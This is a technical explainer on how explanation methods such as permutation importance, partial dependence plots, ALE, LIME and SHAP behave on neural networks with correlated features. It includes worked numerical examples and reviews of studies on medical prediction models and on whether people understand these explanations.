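The features of the example network are independent, so any value of x1 can occur with any value of x3. Features in real tables are rarely independent. For example, older patients tend to have higher blood pressure, and houses with more rooms tend to have more floor space. Changing one feature of a row while keeping the others fixed can therefore produce a row unlike any in the data. The network still returns a prediction for that row, and permutation importance, PDPs, LIME and SHAP all use such predictions.

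### Where the impossible rows come from

An *off-data input* is a combination of feature values that does not occur in the data. Each method has its own way of creating them:

- Shuffling gives a row some other row's value. If an analyst shuffles pregnancy status in a table that also records gender, the network has to score pregnant men as often as pregnant women, as Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019) point out in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*.
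- A PDP or ICE curve uses the whole grid for every case, so a two-room house gets a prediction for the floor space of a mansion.
- LIME perturbs each feature separately, whether or not the new values go together.
- SHAP with marginal masking combines some of the case's own values with another row's values for the rest, so a pensioner's employment status can end up next to a child's age.

Training does little to control a network's predictions for off-data inputs. It adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the training rows, so two networks that make the same predictions on those rows have the same loss, however much they differ elsewhere. Pfister and Bühlmann (2026), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, remark that extrapolating beyond the data is straightforward for parametric models but challenging for nonparametric ones, which do not assume a fixed formula. A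 neural network is flexible enough that its predictions outside the data can take almost any shape, whereas a linear regression continues in a straight line.

If the weighted sum inside a ReLU unit is negative for every training row, the unit outputs 0 for all of them, and small changes to its weights have no effect on the loss. Gradient-based training therefore leaves those weights unchanged, unless the procedure also penalises large weights. An off-data input may still switch the unit on.

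### Two features that are always equal

Suppose a table has two features, u and v, that are always equal, like the readings of two sensors in the same room. Both are uniform on [−1, 1]. A network computes

g = u + 10·ReLU(u − v − 1).

The ReLU outputs a positive value only if u exceeds v by more than 1. In every real case u = v, so the ReLU receives −1 and outputs 0, and g = u. We again assume that the true outcome equals the network's output on every real case.

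To compute the PDP of u at 1, the analyst sets u to 1 in every row and leaves v unchanged. The ReLU is then on in every row with a negative v, and its average output across all rows is 1/4. This makes the PDP 1 + 10/4 = 3.5, although the network predicts 1 for every real case with u = 1. For any positive u, the ReLU is on when v is between −1 and u − 1, and its average output is u²/4, so the PDP is u + 2.5·u². For negative u, the PDP is u. The PDP of v should be flat, but it is 2.5·v² for negative v and 0 for positive v.

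For permutation importance, let d be the difference between the shuffled value of u and the row's v. In one row out of eight, d is greater than 1 and the ReLU switches on. The error is d + 10·ReLU(d − 1). Its mean square has three parts:

- d² averages 2/3.
- The cross term, 20·d·ReLU(d − 1), averages 5/4.
- 100·ReLU(d − 1)² averages 25/12.

They add up to an importance of 4 for u. When v is shuffled, only the ReLU term contributes to the error, so the importance of v is 25/12, or about 2.08. Without the ReLU term, the importances would be 2/3 for u and 0 for v.

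SHAP with marginal masking inherits the problem, because its expected predictions are heights of PDPs. For the case u = v = 1:

| Known features | Expected prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| u | 3.5 |
| v | 0 |
| u, v | 1 |

If u comes first in the order, it gets 3.5 and v gets 1 − 3.5 = −2.5. If v comes first, it gets 0 and u gets 1. The SHAP values are the averages, 2.25 for u and −1.25 for v. They correctly add up to 1, but an analyst would conclude that the high reading of v lowered the prediction considerably.

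A local linear fit is correct if it is narrow enough, because the ReLU is off near any real case and the slopes there are 1 for u and 0 for v. With a wide kernel, LIME is wrong in the same way as the other methods. If it draws u and v independently from their distributions and does not weight the samples by distance, the slopes are 1.94 and −0.94.

PDPs, permutation importance and SHAP therefore all indicate that v matters. This agreement between global and local methods offers little reassurance, because all three results come from the same ReLU on inputs that never occur. If the coefficient of the ReLU were c instead of 10, the importance of v would be c²/48 and its SHAP value at u = v = 1 would be −c/8. With c = 100, the importance of v would be about 208, yet predictions for real cases would not change. Random initial weights are usually much smaller than 10, so one idle unit would normally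 distort these results less, but a wide network can have many idle units.

Off-data inputs can also make an important feature look unimportant. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a function of two features whose data lie on a ring. The output varies with the first feature, yet that feature's marginal SHAP value is 0 at every point on the ring, because SHAP also averages over points off the ring. Researchers have also built models whose explanations hide what the models rely on.

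### How trained networks behave

The network g is artificial, so it can't show how often training produces anything like it. Hooker and colleagues looked for the effect in models trained on simulated data. The true outcome was

x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0·x6 + 0.5·x7 + 0.8·x8 + 1.2·x9 + 1.5·x10,

plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. All ten features were uniform on [0, 1]. They were independent except for x1 and x2, which had a correlation parameter of either 0 or 0.9. In each of 50 simulations, Hooker and colleagues drew 2,000 rows, trained a linear regression, a random forest and a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units, and ranked the features by permutation importance on the training data.

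For a linear function, permutation importance with squared error is twice the squared coefficient times the feature's variance, regardless of how the features are correlated. So x1 and x2 should tie with x3, x4 and x5 and rank below x9. With independent features, all three kinds of model ranked the features correctly. With a correlation of 0.9, the linear regression still ranked them correctly, but the forest and the neural network both ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, and often above x9.

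More data only partly corrected the inflated ranks of correlated features. In another simulation, Hooker and colleagues lowered the coefficients of x1 and x2 to 0.8 and varied their correlation and the number of rows, from 100 to 5,000. Weak correlations inflated the ranks of x1 and x2 in small samples but not in large ones. With strong correlations, the inflation shrank as the sample grew, but their average rank never fell below 5, where rank 1 is the least important feature. It should have been 4, because three features were tied at 0.8.

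To find the cause, they used an even simpler outcome, x1 plus a little noise, with an irrelevant x2 that had a correlation of 0.9 with x1. They trained 100 forests and 100 neural networks on 200 rows each. The real rows lay close to the diagonal of the square, but the shuffled rows filled all of it. The forests erred systematically in the empty corners, because a tree's prediction there is an average of real outcomes from one end of the diagonal or the other. The neural networks erred less predictably, and their predictions varied much more from network to network in the empty corners than near the data, enough to make x2 look important.

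*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the ten-feature simulation, again with 2,000 rows and 50 repetitions, and found no such inflation for neural networks. At a correlation of 0.9, the importance of x1 and x2 rose for the forest, but for the linear regression and the neural network it stayed close to its value with independent features. The networks explained about 99% of the variance on new data, so they had presumably learned something close to the true linear formula and extended it into the corners that had no data. The two studies used different software. Their results suggest that some networks extrapolate well and others don't, and that an analyst cannot tell which kind she has from its accuracy on real cases.

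Borgonovo and colleagues give an example of this last point with the Boston house prices. Of the three models they selected, a linear regression with terms for pairs of features fit the test data best, with an R² of 0.92. Yet the permutation importance of ZN, the share of land zoned for large lots, was about 220, while the variance of the prices is only 84. SHAP also gave an implausible result for a house with a market value of 8.8 (in thousands of dollars) and a predicted value of 6.0. The SHAP value of its property tax rate was 448, and one of the predictions used to calculate it was a price of about −1,000.

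For a neural network on the same data, shuffling within realistic limits left the order of the top features unchanged but cut the importance of one of the top two to about a quarter of its value under unrestricted shuffling. Restricted shuffling lowers the scores of correlated features even when a model is perfectly linear, so the drop does not prove that the network extrapolated badly.

### Accumulated local effects

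A PDP goes wrong because it moves cases a long way from where they really are, but averaging only the real cases at each value would mix in the effects of correlated features. Apley and Zhu (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, propose *accumulated local effects* (ALE), which avoid both problems by using small changes to real cases:

1. Cut the feature's range into K intervals.
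2. For each case, move the feature to the upper edge of its interval, then to the lower edge, and run the network both times. The other features keep their values.
3. Subtract the lower prediction from the upper one, and average these differences over the cases in each interval.
4. Starting from the lowest interval, add up the averages to get a curve.
5. Shift the curve so that its average over the data is 0.

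In symbols, if interval k runs from z_(k−1) to z_k and contains n_k cases, the curve before the shift is

ALE_j(v) = Σ_k (1/n_k)·Σ_i [f(z_k, x_rest of case i) − f(z_(k−1), x_rest of case i)],

where k runs over all the intervals up to the one that contains v, and i over the cases in interval k. With very narrow intervals, ALE averages the network's slope at each value over the cases that really have that value, then adds up the slopes.

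With ten intervals, a case with u = v = 0.5 belongs to the interval from 0.4 to 0.6. The network returns 0.6 when u is moved to the upper edge and 0.4 when u is moved to the lower edge, since u never gets far enough from v to switch on the ReLU. The difference is 0.2 for every case, so the ALE curve of u is correctly a straight line with a slope of 1. Moving v to either edge doesn't change the output, so the ALE curve of v is correctly flat.

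Taking differences also removes the effects of correlated features. Herbinger and colleagues use the function 3·x1·x2 + x3 + 2·x4 with data in which x4 tends to be high when x3 is high. But x3 has the same value at both edges of the interval and drops out of the difference, so the ALE curve of x4 has a slope of exactly 2.

According to Apley and Zhu, ALE also needs fewer predictions than partial dependence: 2·N for N cases instead of K·N, where K is the number of grid values. With 10,000 cases and 20 grid values, that is 20,000 predictions instead of 200,000. For the joint effect of two features, it is 40,000 instead of 4 million.

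The main choice is the width of the intervals. If a single interval covered the whole range of u, the curve would rise by 4.5 between −1 and 1, as the PDP does, instead of by 2. Very narrow intervals contain few cases, which makes the averages noisy.

ALE curves don't solve the problem of cancellation either. In the example network, the slopes of 3 and −3 still average to 0, so the ALE curve of x1 is as flat as its PDP. When features are correlated and also interact, an ALE curve may not describe any single case. For example, if u and v are always equal and a network computes u·v, each case's ICE curve for u is a straight line with slope v, but the ALE curve is the parabola u²/2 because it accumulates slopes from different cases.

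An ALE curve shows a feature's effect, not its importance, so Borgonovo and colleagues derive two importance scores from the differences in step 3. The first score averages the squared slopes and rescales the result. In the ten-feature simulation, it gave x1 and x2 the same importance as x3, x4 and x5 even at a correlation of 0.9, which matches the coefficients. For the network g, it would be 1 for u and 0 for v. The second averages the squared differences, and in the same simulation its values and ranking were far from the truth. Both scores depend on the choice of intervals.

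### Conditional permutation and refitting

*Conditional permutation* replaces a feature's value with one that is plausible given the other features in the row. For example, an 80-year-old patient might get the blood pressure of another patient of about the same age. Choosing plausible values is difficult because it requires a model of each feature given all the others. Hooker and colleagues say in their paper's subtitle that variable importance "Requires at least One More Model".

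Fisher and colleagues proposed predicting a feature from the other features, shuffling the prediction errors among the rows, and adding them back to the predictions. The new values stay closer to the data, but some can still fall outside the feature's range. Borgonovo and colleagues therefore first use each feature's ranks to convert it to a normal distribution, then shuffle the errors on that scale and convert back. They prove that the altered rows follow the same distribution as the real ones if the features depend on each other as they would in a multivariate normal distribution (a "Gaussian copula"). Real datasets may not satisfy this condition.

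The choice of the extra model can greatly change the result. In the Boston regression, this method reduced the importance of ZN from about 220 to 0.72. A related method, which generates artificial copies of the features (knockoffs), reduced it only to 54.

Unlike ordinary permutation, conditional permutation measures the information that a feature adds to the others. In the ten-feature simulation, the correct conditional importance of x1 is 0.167 when the features are independent and 0.033 when x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9. The second value is lower than the importance of x7 (0.044), even though x7's coefficient is half as large as x1's. For the network g, the only plausible value of u given v is v itself, so conditional permutation changes nothing and both features have an importance of 0. Deleting every feature with zero importance would therefore remove all the information the network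 uses to predict.

Refitting without the feature also avoids off-data inputs, but it can also give u low importance, because the new network can use v instead. With perfect predictions and squared error, conditional permutation importance is twice the leave-one-covariate-out importance, even for correlated features. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, an earlier version of the same paper, Hooker and Mentch (2019) prove a similar relation for linear models. In their simulations, conditional permutation and three kinds of refitting ranked the features in about the same order for forests, neural networks and linear models.

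A simpler remedy is to treat correlated features as a group. The most reliable check Hooker and Mentch know of is to remove or shuffle pairs of features together and then refit the model. Refitting is unnecessary for the network g. If each row receives both u and v from the same other row, the two stay equal, the ReLU stays off, and the pair has an importance of 2/3. This is correct for the pair, but it does not show which of the two features the network uses. Grouping works less well when every feature in a table is somewhat correlated with every other.

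### Conditional SHAP

SHAP has a conditional version as well, which averages over the unknown features given the known ones. Herbinger and colleagues prove a formula for the difference it makes. For a set S of known features,

conditional v(S) − marginal v(S) = E[(w − 1)·f(x_S, X_rest)],

where w is how many times more likely the values X_rest are among cases that match the known features than in the dataset as a whole. A combination that never occurs has w = 0, so it drops out of the conditional version entirely.

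When u = v = 1, either feature determines the other, so the expected prediction is 1 whether the analyst knows u, v or both. Whichever feature comes first in the order gets 1 and the other gets 0, so averaging over the two orders gives each a SHAP value of 0.5. No off-data input affects this result, but v gets half the credit for a prediction that would stay the same if v changed slightly.

Conditional SHAP values are difficult to compute because, as Sarpong and Commey note, they require estimating conditional expectations in many dimensions. Each of the credit card network's 8.4 million sets of known features has its own conditional distribution. Averaging over matching cases soon becomes impossible as the number of known features grows. If ten features are known and each only has to fall in the same quarter of its range, there are about a million combinations, so a table of 10,000 rows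 has no cases for almost all of them. Analysts therefore have to rely on a model of the features, which can be wrong. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the marginal version is more widely used because conditional distributions are difficult to sample from.

### True to the model or true to the data

The methods now give several different answers for the same network:

| Method, on g | u | v | Off-data inputs |
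|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 4 | 2.08 | Many |
| Marginal SHAP at u = v = 1 | 2.25 | −1.25 | Many |
| LIME slopes, no distance weighting | 1.94 | −0.94 | Many |
| LIME slopes, narrow kernel | 1 | 0 | Only close to real cases |
| ALE slopes | 1 | 0 | Only close to real cases |
| Conditional permutation importance | 0 | 0 | None |
| Conditional SHAP at u = v = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |

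The dispute over marginal and conditional methods takes its usual name from a 2020 paper by Chen and colleagues, *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, which argues that the choice depends on the application.

The case for marginal methods is strongest in an audit. Suppose a lender's network uses income and ignores postcode, but rich applicants tend to live in certain postcodes. Conditional SHAP gives postcode some credit because an applicant's postcode helps predict her score. An auditor might then wrongly accuse the lender of scoring people by where they live, and an applicant might wrongly expect a better score after moving house. Marginal SHAP gives postcode exactly 0 because changing it never affects the network's output, even for off-data inputs.

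Conditional methods make more sense for learning about the world from the network. Hooker and colleagues are interested in the true relationship between the features and the outcome, which they contrast with a "model audit" that takes the trained model as given and summarises its behaviour. For a scientist, the ReLU in g is an accident of training that gives no information about the sensors or the room. Conditional methods also help with proxies. If the lender's network uses postcode but not ethnicity, marginal SHAP gives ethnicity a value of 0. Conditional SHAP can show that the scores are associated with ethnicity, but not whether the network uses ethnicity directly.

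A marginal method correctly shows that the function g depends on v, but this result does not describe real cases, where v has no separate effect. A conditional method correctly shows that v is informative about the prediction, which does not establish that the network uses v. ALE and a narrow local fit seem better than either for showing how the network responds to small changes in real cases, though Hooker and Mentch point out that such methods can miss a threshold that lies away from the observed data.

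The network's behavior on off-data inputs matters if the correlation between u and v might break down after deployment. Suppose the sensor for v develops a fault and reads −0.5 when u is 1. The network's prediction jumps from 1 to 6. An analyst who had looked only at real cases would have had no warning, whereas the marginal methods would have shown her that v could matter. She still could not have used them to estimate how much it would matter, because they swap readings at random and sensors do not fail that way.

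Before choosing, an analyst can check how strangely the network behaves off the data by comparing its predictions for shuffled rows with those for real rows. Borgonovo and colleagues overlay the two distributions in one plot. For g, the real predictions all lie between −1 and 1, but after shuffling u some come close to 11. Predictions far outside the normal range clearly indicate a problem, but a network can also be wrong off the data when its predictions stay within that range.

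## Reading global and local explanations side by side

The simplest way to combine global and local explanations is to compute a global summary and a few local explanations of the same network, then compare them. Researchers tend to treat a match as a good sign, and some conclude from it that the network deserves trust. A mismatch is often more useful. In the example network, the mismatch between the PDP and the SHAP values of x1 leads the analyst to x2, the feature that x1 interacts with.

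### The procedure

Analysts usually start with the whole dataset and work down to single cases:

| Step | Question | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Measure accuracy on unseen cases | Does the network predict well enough to be worth explaining? | Stop altogether if a trivial rule does as well |
| 2. Rank the features by permutation importance | Which features do the predictions rely on? | Go no further down the list once a score is no bigger than its variation between shuffles |
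| 3. Plot PDPs with ICE curves for the leading features | Which way does each feature move the predictions, and is it the same for every case? | Leave a feature once its centred ICE curves coincide |
| 4. Explain typical, borderline and misclassified cases with LIME or SHAP | What drove these predictions? | Stop adding cases when new ones show no new pattern |
| 5. Compare each local sign and size with the curve at that value | Does the curve describe this case? | Ignore gaps that are within sampling error |
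| 6. Investigate the mismatches | Does the gap come from an interaction, off-data inputs or a mistake? | Stop when the suspected cause correctly predicts the gap in new cases |

It is easy to skip checking a network's accuracy before explaining its predictions. Hakkoum, Idri and colleagues (2023), in *Does Categorical Encoding Affect the Interpretability of a Multilayer Perceptron*, trained a small network to predict whether breast cancer would come back. Of the 286 patients in their data, 201 had no recurrence, so always predicting "no recurrence" would be right 70% of the time. The network was right for 60% or 62% of the test cases, depending on how they encoded the features. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random patient with a recurrence above one without, was about 0.40, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. They acknowledged the very low performance but still explained the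 network with a decision tree and SHAP. That made some sense for comparing the two encodings, which was their purpose, but a doctor could not have learned anything about recurrence from the explanations.

In step 4, typical cases show whether the global explanations hold for ordinary patients. Borderline cases matter because a small effect can change the decision. Misclassified cases matter because the network may have relied on the wrong features. If the analyst uses LIME, she should discard any explanation whose surrogate model fits the network's outputs poorly.

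Step 5 requires quantities in the same units. A SHAP value is comparable to the height of the PDP minus the average prediction, and a LIME slope is comparable to the slope of the PDP. Permutation importance has no sign, so this step leaves it out.

### From x1 to x2

Suppose that an output above 0 in the example network means "yes", and that the true outcomes equal the outputs. The network then passes the accuracy check, with no misclassified cases to explain. The permutation importances are 6, 6 and 2/3, so all three features are worth plotting. The PDP of x1 is flat, but half of its ICE curves rise and half fall. The analyst can now tell that x1 interacts with another feature, but not which one.

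She explains four cases with SHAP, and with LIME at a kernel width of 1. The last of them is borderline.

| Case (x1, x2, x3) | Output | PDP of x1, minus the average | SHAP value of x1 | LIME slope of x1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1, 0.2) | 1.7 | 0 | 0.75 | 2.89 |
| (0.5, −1, 0.2) | −1.3 | 0 | −0.75 | −2.89 |
| (−0.8, 1, 0.3) | −2.1 | 0 | −1.2 | 2.89 |
| (−0.1, −1, −0.2) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.15 | −2.89 |

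For x3, the PDP matches the SHAP values exactly in all four cases, so x3 needs no further work. For x1, it matches in none of them. The first two cases differ only in x2, yet their SHAP values for x1 have opposite signs, so x2 must be responsible.

The LIME slopes show the same thing more directly, because they are positive when x2 is 1 and negative when x2 is −1. The signs of the SHAP values are harder to read, since they also depend on whether x1 is above or below its average of 0. Dividing each SHAP value by x1 gives 1.5, −1.5, 1.5 and −1.5, which also separates the cases by x2.

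Two cases picked from the data rarely differ in just one feature, but an analyst can construct such a pair. She measures the slope of one case's ICE curve for x1, then changes one other feature and measures the slope again. The slope stays at 3 when she changes x3 but becomes −3 when she changes x2. Each slope takes two predictions, so testing one feature in the credit card network for interactions with all 22 others would take only 46 predictions. The test can miss an interaction if the new value happens to leave the slope unchanged, so it's worth repeating from a few different cases.

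To confirm the result, she computes the joint partial dependence on x1 and x2, which is 3·x1·x2. Adding the partial dependence on x3 gives 1.7, −1.3, −2.1 and 0.1 for the four cases. These sums equal the network's outputs, so the two functions fully account for the four predictions.

In the borderline case, someone who relied on the three PDPs would expect an output of −0.2, because only x3 has a PDP that isn't flat. They would therefore predict "no", but the network's answer is "yes".

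The comparison also depends on which cases the analyst picks. At x1 = 0, the SHAP value of x1 is 0 whatever x2 is, so a handful of cases near the middle of x1's range would all have matched the flat PDP. The analyst should pick cases from across the range of each feature she wants to check, especially the ends.

The importance of x1 and its flat PDP already bounded the typical size of these mismatches. The local explanations add the direction of each mismatch, which reveals the feature that interacts with x1.

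### Acting on a wrong curve

Sometimes the explanations agree with each other but contradict what experts know. For example, a network might predict that concrete gets weaker with age when engineers know that it gets stronger. The analyst can collect more data or drop the feature. She can also retrain the network with the right curve as a target, a method Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026) propose in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*.

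Ordinary training minimises the prediction error alone. Claes and colleagues minimise

(1 − λ)·(mean squared prediction error) + λ·(mean squared gap between the network's PDP and the target curve),

where λ is between 0 and 1. The user needs to know the shape of the target curve, but not its exact values. For concrete, they assumed that strength depends on the logarithm of age, so the target is a·ln(age) + b with unknown a and b. The training goes like this:

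1. Fit a and b to the true outcomes, using age alone.
2. Train the network on the combined loss for 50 passes through the data.
3. Adjust a and b to fit the network's current PDP.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

They also compared the curves both at the ages in the training data and at evenly spaced ages over the whole range of interest, including ages with no data.

The concrete dataset has 1,030 samples with eight features, but the networks trained on only 100, 50 or 25 samples. The constraint reduced the prediction error most with the smallest training sets, and the advantage disappeared with enough training samples. In a harder test, the training data excluded all concrete older than 15 days. The ordinary networks did badly on the older concrete, and comparing the curves only at the training ages did not reliably help. The networks with evenly spaced targets did nearly as well as networks trained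 on all ages.

The results were similar on a dataset of about a million inland water sites, where the target was a logarithmic relation between alkalinity and pH. Networks trained only on low-alkalinity sites predicted pH at the other sites far better with evenly spaced targets. Comparing the curves only at the training values gave the worst models, worse than using no constraint. On a simulated problem with correlated features, constrained networks with 50 training cases were about as accurate as ordinary networks with 300.

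Much of this benefit comes from the extra information the user gives the network about what happens to old concrete. The method would presumably do harm if the user were badly wrong. Claes and colleagues tested this and found that the method tolerates errors in the target as long as the target is reasonably close to the truth.

The constraint has a side effect on off-data inputs. In the network with two sensors that always agree, computing a PDP activates the ReLU that is inactive on every training row. A flat target for the PDP of v would therefore penalise that ReLU and push its outgoing weight towards zero.

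But the constraint controls only an average. In the example network, the correct PDP of x1 is flat, and so are the PDPs of x1 for x3 alone and for −3·x1·x2 + x3. Matching a flat target therefore doesn't distinguish these functions, even though the last one reverses the interaction. Claes and colleagues suggest using ICE curves as targets in future work, to handle effects that cancel in the PDP. Once an analyst has trained a network to produce a certain curve, that curve is no longer evidence that the network learned the relationship from the data.

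### A hypertension model

*On the interpretability of machine learning-based model for predicting hypertension* (Elshawi, Al-Mallah and Sakr, 2019) is a worked example with real patients that follows roughly the same order of steps. It explains a random forest rather than a neural network, but its methods all treat the model as a black box. The data came from 23,095 patients who took a treadmill stress test at hospitals around Detroit between 1991 and 2009. About 35% of them developed hypertension within ten years. The forest used 13 features to predict who would, and had an AUC of 0.93, the highest of six models including a neural network.

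Age had the highest permutation importance, followed by resting systolic blood pressure. In the PDP for age, the predicted risk rose from 0.25 to 0.5 at age 65 and then levelled off. The predicted risk fell as exercise capacity increased and rose with resting diastolic pressure. Elshawi and colleagues also measured interactions with the H-statistic, which estimates how much of the variation in the predictions depends on features jointly. They found considerable interactions, the strongest involving age.

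Elshawi and colleagues then used both LIME and Shapley values to explain the predictions for 20 patients. Two of the predictions were correct, nine were false alarms and nine were missed cases. To choose the errors, they split the false alarms and the missed cases into groups by predicted probability and took three patients from each group, one near the maximum age, one near the minimum and one near the average.

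For a 36-year-old with a high exercise capacity, LIME and the Shapley values both gave age and exercise capacity as the main reasons for the low predicted risk, in line with the PDPs. For the next patient, a 65-year-old, the forest correctly predicted a high risk, with a probability of 0.98. LIME showed that age raised this patient's predicted risk, but the Shapley values showed that age and the four other features in the explanation all lowered it.

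Elshawi and colleagues conclude that explanation methods can differ and that global and local methods can be equally valid, depending on the application. But the differences here follow a pattern. For 15 of the 20 patients, the paper states or clearly implies the direction of the age effect under both methods:

| Prediction | Ages of the patients | Effect of age on the risk, LIME | Effect of age on the risk, Shapley |
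|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 56 to 88 (five patients) | Raises it | Lowers it |
| High risk | 29 and 43 | Lowers it | Raises it |
| Low risk | 64, 78 and 80 | Raises it | Raises it |
| Low risk | 19 to 48 (five patients) | Lowers it | Lowers it |

The average age was 49, and the PDP rises with age, so age should raise the predicted risk for patients older than that and lower it for younger ones. LIME matches the PDP for all 15 patients. The Shapley values match it for all eight patients with a low predicted risk and contradict it for all seven with a high predicted risk.

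An interaction is unlikely to produce such a clean reversal. It seems more likely that the software calculated contributions to the probability of *low* risk for every patient, and that the text describes them as contributions to high risk whenever the forest predicted high risk. This would also explain the 65-year-old's result, because the Shapley values for a risk of 0.98 must have a large positive total, which is hard to reach if all five features in the explanation have negative values. If the signs are reversed, the three methods agree about age in all 15 cases.

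A mismatch can come from a reporting mistake as well as from the model. Comparing each local explanation with the partial dependence plot makes such a mistake easy to spot, while two local explanations alone would not show which was wrong.

Even with the signs corrected, the explanations match only in direction. The forest has strong interactions involving age, so the size of age's effect must vary between patients. Elshawi and colleagues suggest that physicians could use LIME to ask how a patient's risk would change in five years. The patient's own ICE curve would answer that better, because the LIME plots in their study describe ranges of values instead of single years. Neither method accounts for the other things that change as a patient gets older.

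### From agreement to trust

In 2021, Hakkoum, Idri and Abnane used feature importance, PDPs and LIME together to explain two types of feed-forward network, a multilayer perceptron (described at the start) and a radial basis function network, whose hidden units respond to how close a case is to a reference point. Both networks diagnosed breast cancer from a standard public dataset, Wisconsin Original. LIME's explanations of single cases were consistent with the two global methods, and Hakkoum and colleagues concluded that global and local techniques "can thus be combined to define the trustworthiness of a black-box model".

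Few medical studies had combined the two. Hakkoum, Abnane and Idri (2022), in *A Systematic Map of Interpretability in Medicine*, searched six digital libraries, found 10,332 candidate papers and selected 179 from the years 1994 to 2020. Neural networks were by far the most common models, with 131 papers. In their later paper on categorical encoding, Hakkoum and colleagues report that in a review of 179 papers, 95 (53%) dealt only with global explanations, 72 (40%) only with local ones, and 10 (6%) with both. (These add up to 177.)

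The step from agreement to trustworthiness is tempting, and it needs at least four premises:

1. The local explanations match the global ones in the cases that the researchers compared.
2. They would also match in the other cases.
3. The methods would not match unless they described the network correctly.
4. If the methods describe the network correctly, its predictions deserve trust.

An importance ranking, a curve and a list of coefficients can't be equal, so whether they match depends on how similar researchers require them to be. Matching signs is a weak standard. In the version of the example network where x2 equals 1 for 75% of the cases, the PDP of x1 has a slope of 1.5. With a narrow kernel, LIME gives slopes of about 3 for three quarters of the cases and −3 for the rest. Most of these slopes have the same sign as the PDP's, but all of them are about twice as steep.

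In the map, Hakkoum and colleagues describe LIME's explanations in their breast cancer study as "almost always in agreement" with the other two methods. The exceptions could be more informative than the cases where the methods agree, because the PDPs describe the exceptions badly. A doctor would want to know whether they were borderline tumours, unusual patients or noise from LIME's random sampling.

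Extending the result to other cases requires a large enough sample. If the PDP has the wrong sign for 10% of cases, an analyst who checks one random case will miss the problem 90% of the time, and one who checks 20 will miss it 12% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one such case, she needs to check 29, or 299 if only 1% of cases are affected. In practice, analysts may check far fewer. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Quantifying Breast Cancer Factors*, a study in Saudi Arabia, applied LIME to six models' predictions for one randomly selected case.

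In the 75% example above, five random cases would have a 24% chance of all having the same sign as the PDP. The analyst would then have no reason to suspect that a quarter of all cases have the opposite sign. Choosing cases at the extremes of the ICE plot is much more efficient than choosing at random, because those cases are the most likely to break the pattern.

Agreement between feature importance, partial dependence plots and local explanations is not independent confirmation that they are right. All three feed altered rows to the same network and read its outputs, so they can share errors when those rows don't resemble the real data.

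The methods may also agree because the network is nearly additive, so that its PDPs describe single cases well. The Wisconsin data might well produce such networks. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Model for the Classification of Breast Cancer* reports 97.7% accuracy with k-nearest neighbours, a simple method that classifies each case from the most similar known cases. Data this easy to classify may not require strong interactions, although high accuracy doesn't rule them out. *Interpretable AI for bio-medical applications*, which explained a deep network trained on Wisconsin breast cancer data, also found trends common to LIME's explanations of single cases and a SHAP summary of the whole test set.

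If the networks are nearly additive, the global and local explanations do match, but the match is little evidence of whether combining them would work for a more complicated network. A test on a network with a known interaction would be more convincing, because it would show whether the comparison reveals that interaction.

The last premise is the weakest. Suppose a hospital accidentally swaps the labels "benign" and "malignant" in all its records. A network trained on those records would be highly accurate when tested against them. Its importance ranking, PDPs and LIME explanations would match each other as well as before, but almost every diagnosis would be wrong. Even permutation importance, the only one of the three methods that uses outcomes, would not reveal the error, because it would compare the predictions with the swapped labels.

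A doctor would spot this error at once because the curves would run in the wrong direction, but she would be relying on her medical knowledge, not on the agreement between the methods. She might miss a less obvious error. For example, if one clinic sends mainly severe cases and uses a different microscope, a network could learn to recognise the microscope. All the methods might then agree on an effect of cell size that looks plausible and correctly describes the network.

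When the PDP and the local explanations agree, the PDP is a reasonable description of single predictions for the features and cases that the analyst compared, so she can use one curve instead of many separate explanations. If the effects match in size as well as sign, any interactions are weak in those cases. Agreement also makes some mistakes less likely, such as a reversed sign, a mislabelled column or a badly chosen kernel width. This evidence is stronger when the analyst has compared more cases and tried harder to find exceptions.

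Comparing global and local explanations doesn't replace other reasons for trusting a medical network, such as accuracy on patients from another hospital. If a network has strong interactions, its local explanations can disagree with its PDPs in every comparison, and it can still diagnose better than an additive network. In the map, Hakkoum and colleagues more modestly suggest that mixing global and local techniques gives more insight to doctors, who then make the final decision. Whether it does depends on whether people understand the explanations.

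### What readers understand

Researchers rarely test this. Of the 179 papers in the map, 142 evaluated their methods on existing historical data and 43 included case studies with data from hospitals or clinics. Only one used a survey. Elshawi and colleagues wrote their explanations for clinicians, but their study had no human participants.

One study that did ask people, *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues, 2023), recruited 50 participants online and analysed the answers of 49, most of them aged 18 to 30. Each participant read about five patients and a model's predictions of coronary heart disease. The models were small decision trees, whose complete reasoning is easy to write in words.

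The local explanation gave the rule that applied to the patient, for instance that he has a high risk because his weight is unhealthy and he drinks more than a certain amount. The global explanation listed all the rules that lead to a high risk, then added which one applied to him. Each had an easy and a hard version, and the hard versions used trees with more branches. The fifth explanation was a list of the features with positive SHAP values.

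Before seeing an explanation, the participants selected the features that they expected to influence the prediction. Afterwards they selected again, and rated the explanation. Sivaprasad and colleagues could therefore measure how well people thought they understood the model, and also the share of features that they classified wrongly:

| Average score, from 0 to 1 | SHAP | Local, easy | Local, hard | Global, easy | Global, hard |
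|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I understand how the model would behave for another patient" | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| "This explanation helps me completely understand" the prediction | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| The explanation is too long | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Features classified wrongly | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

The participants felt they understood the local and global explanations about equally well, and the small differences in these ratings were not statistically significant. But they made more than twice as many errors with the global explanations as with the local ones (p < 0.001). The hard global explanation got the highest rating for understanding and also produced the most errors.

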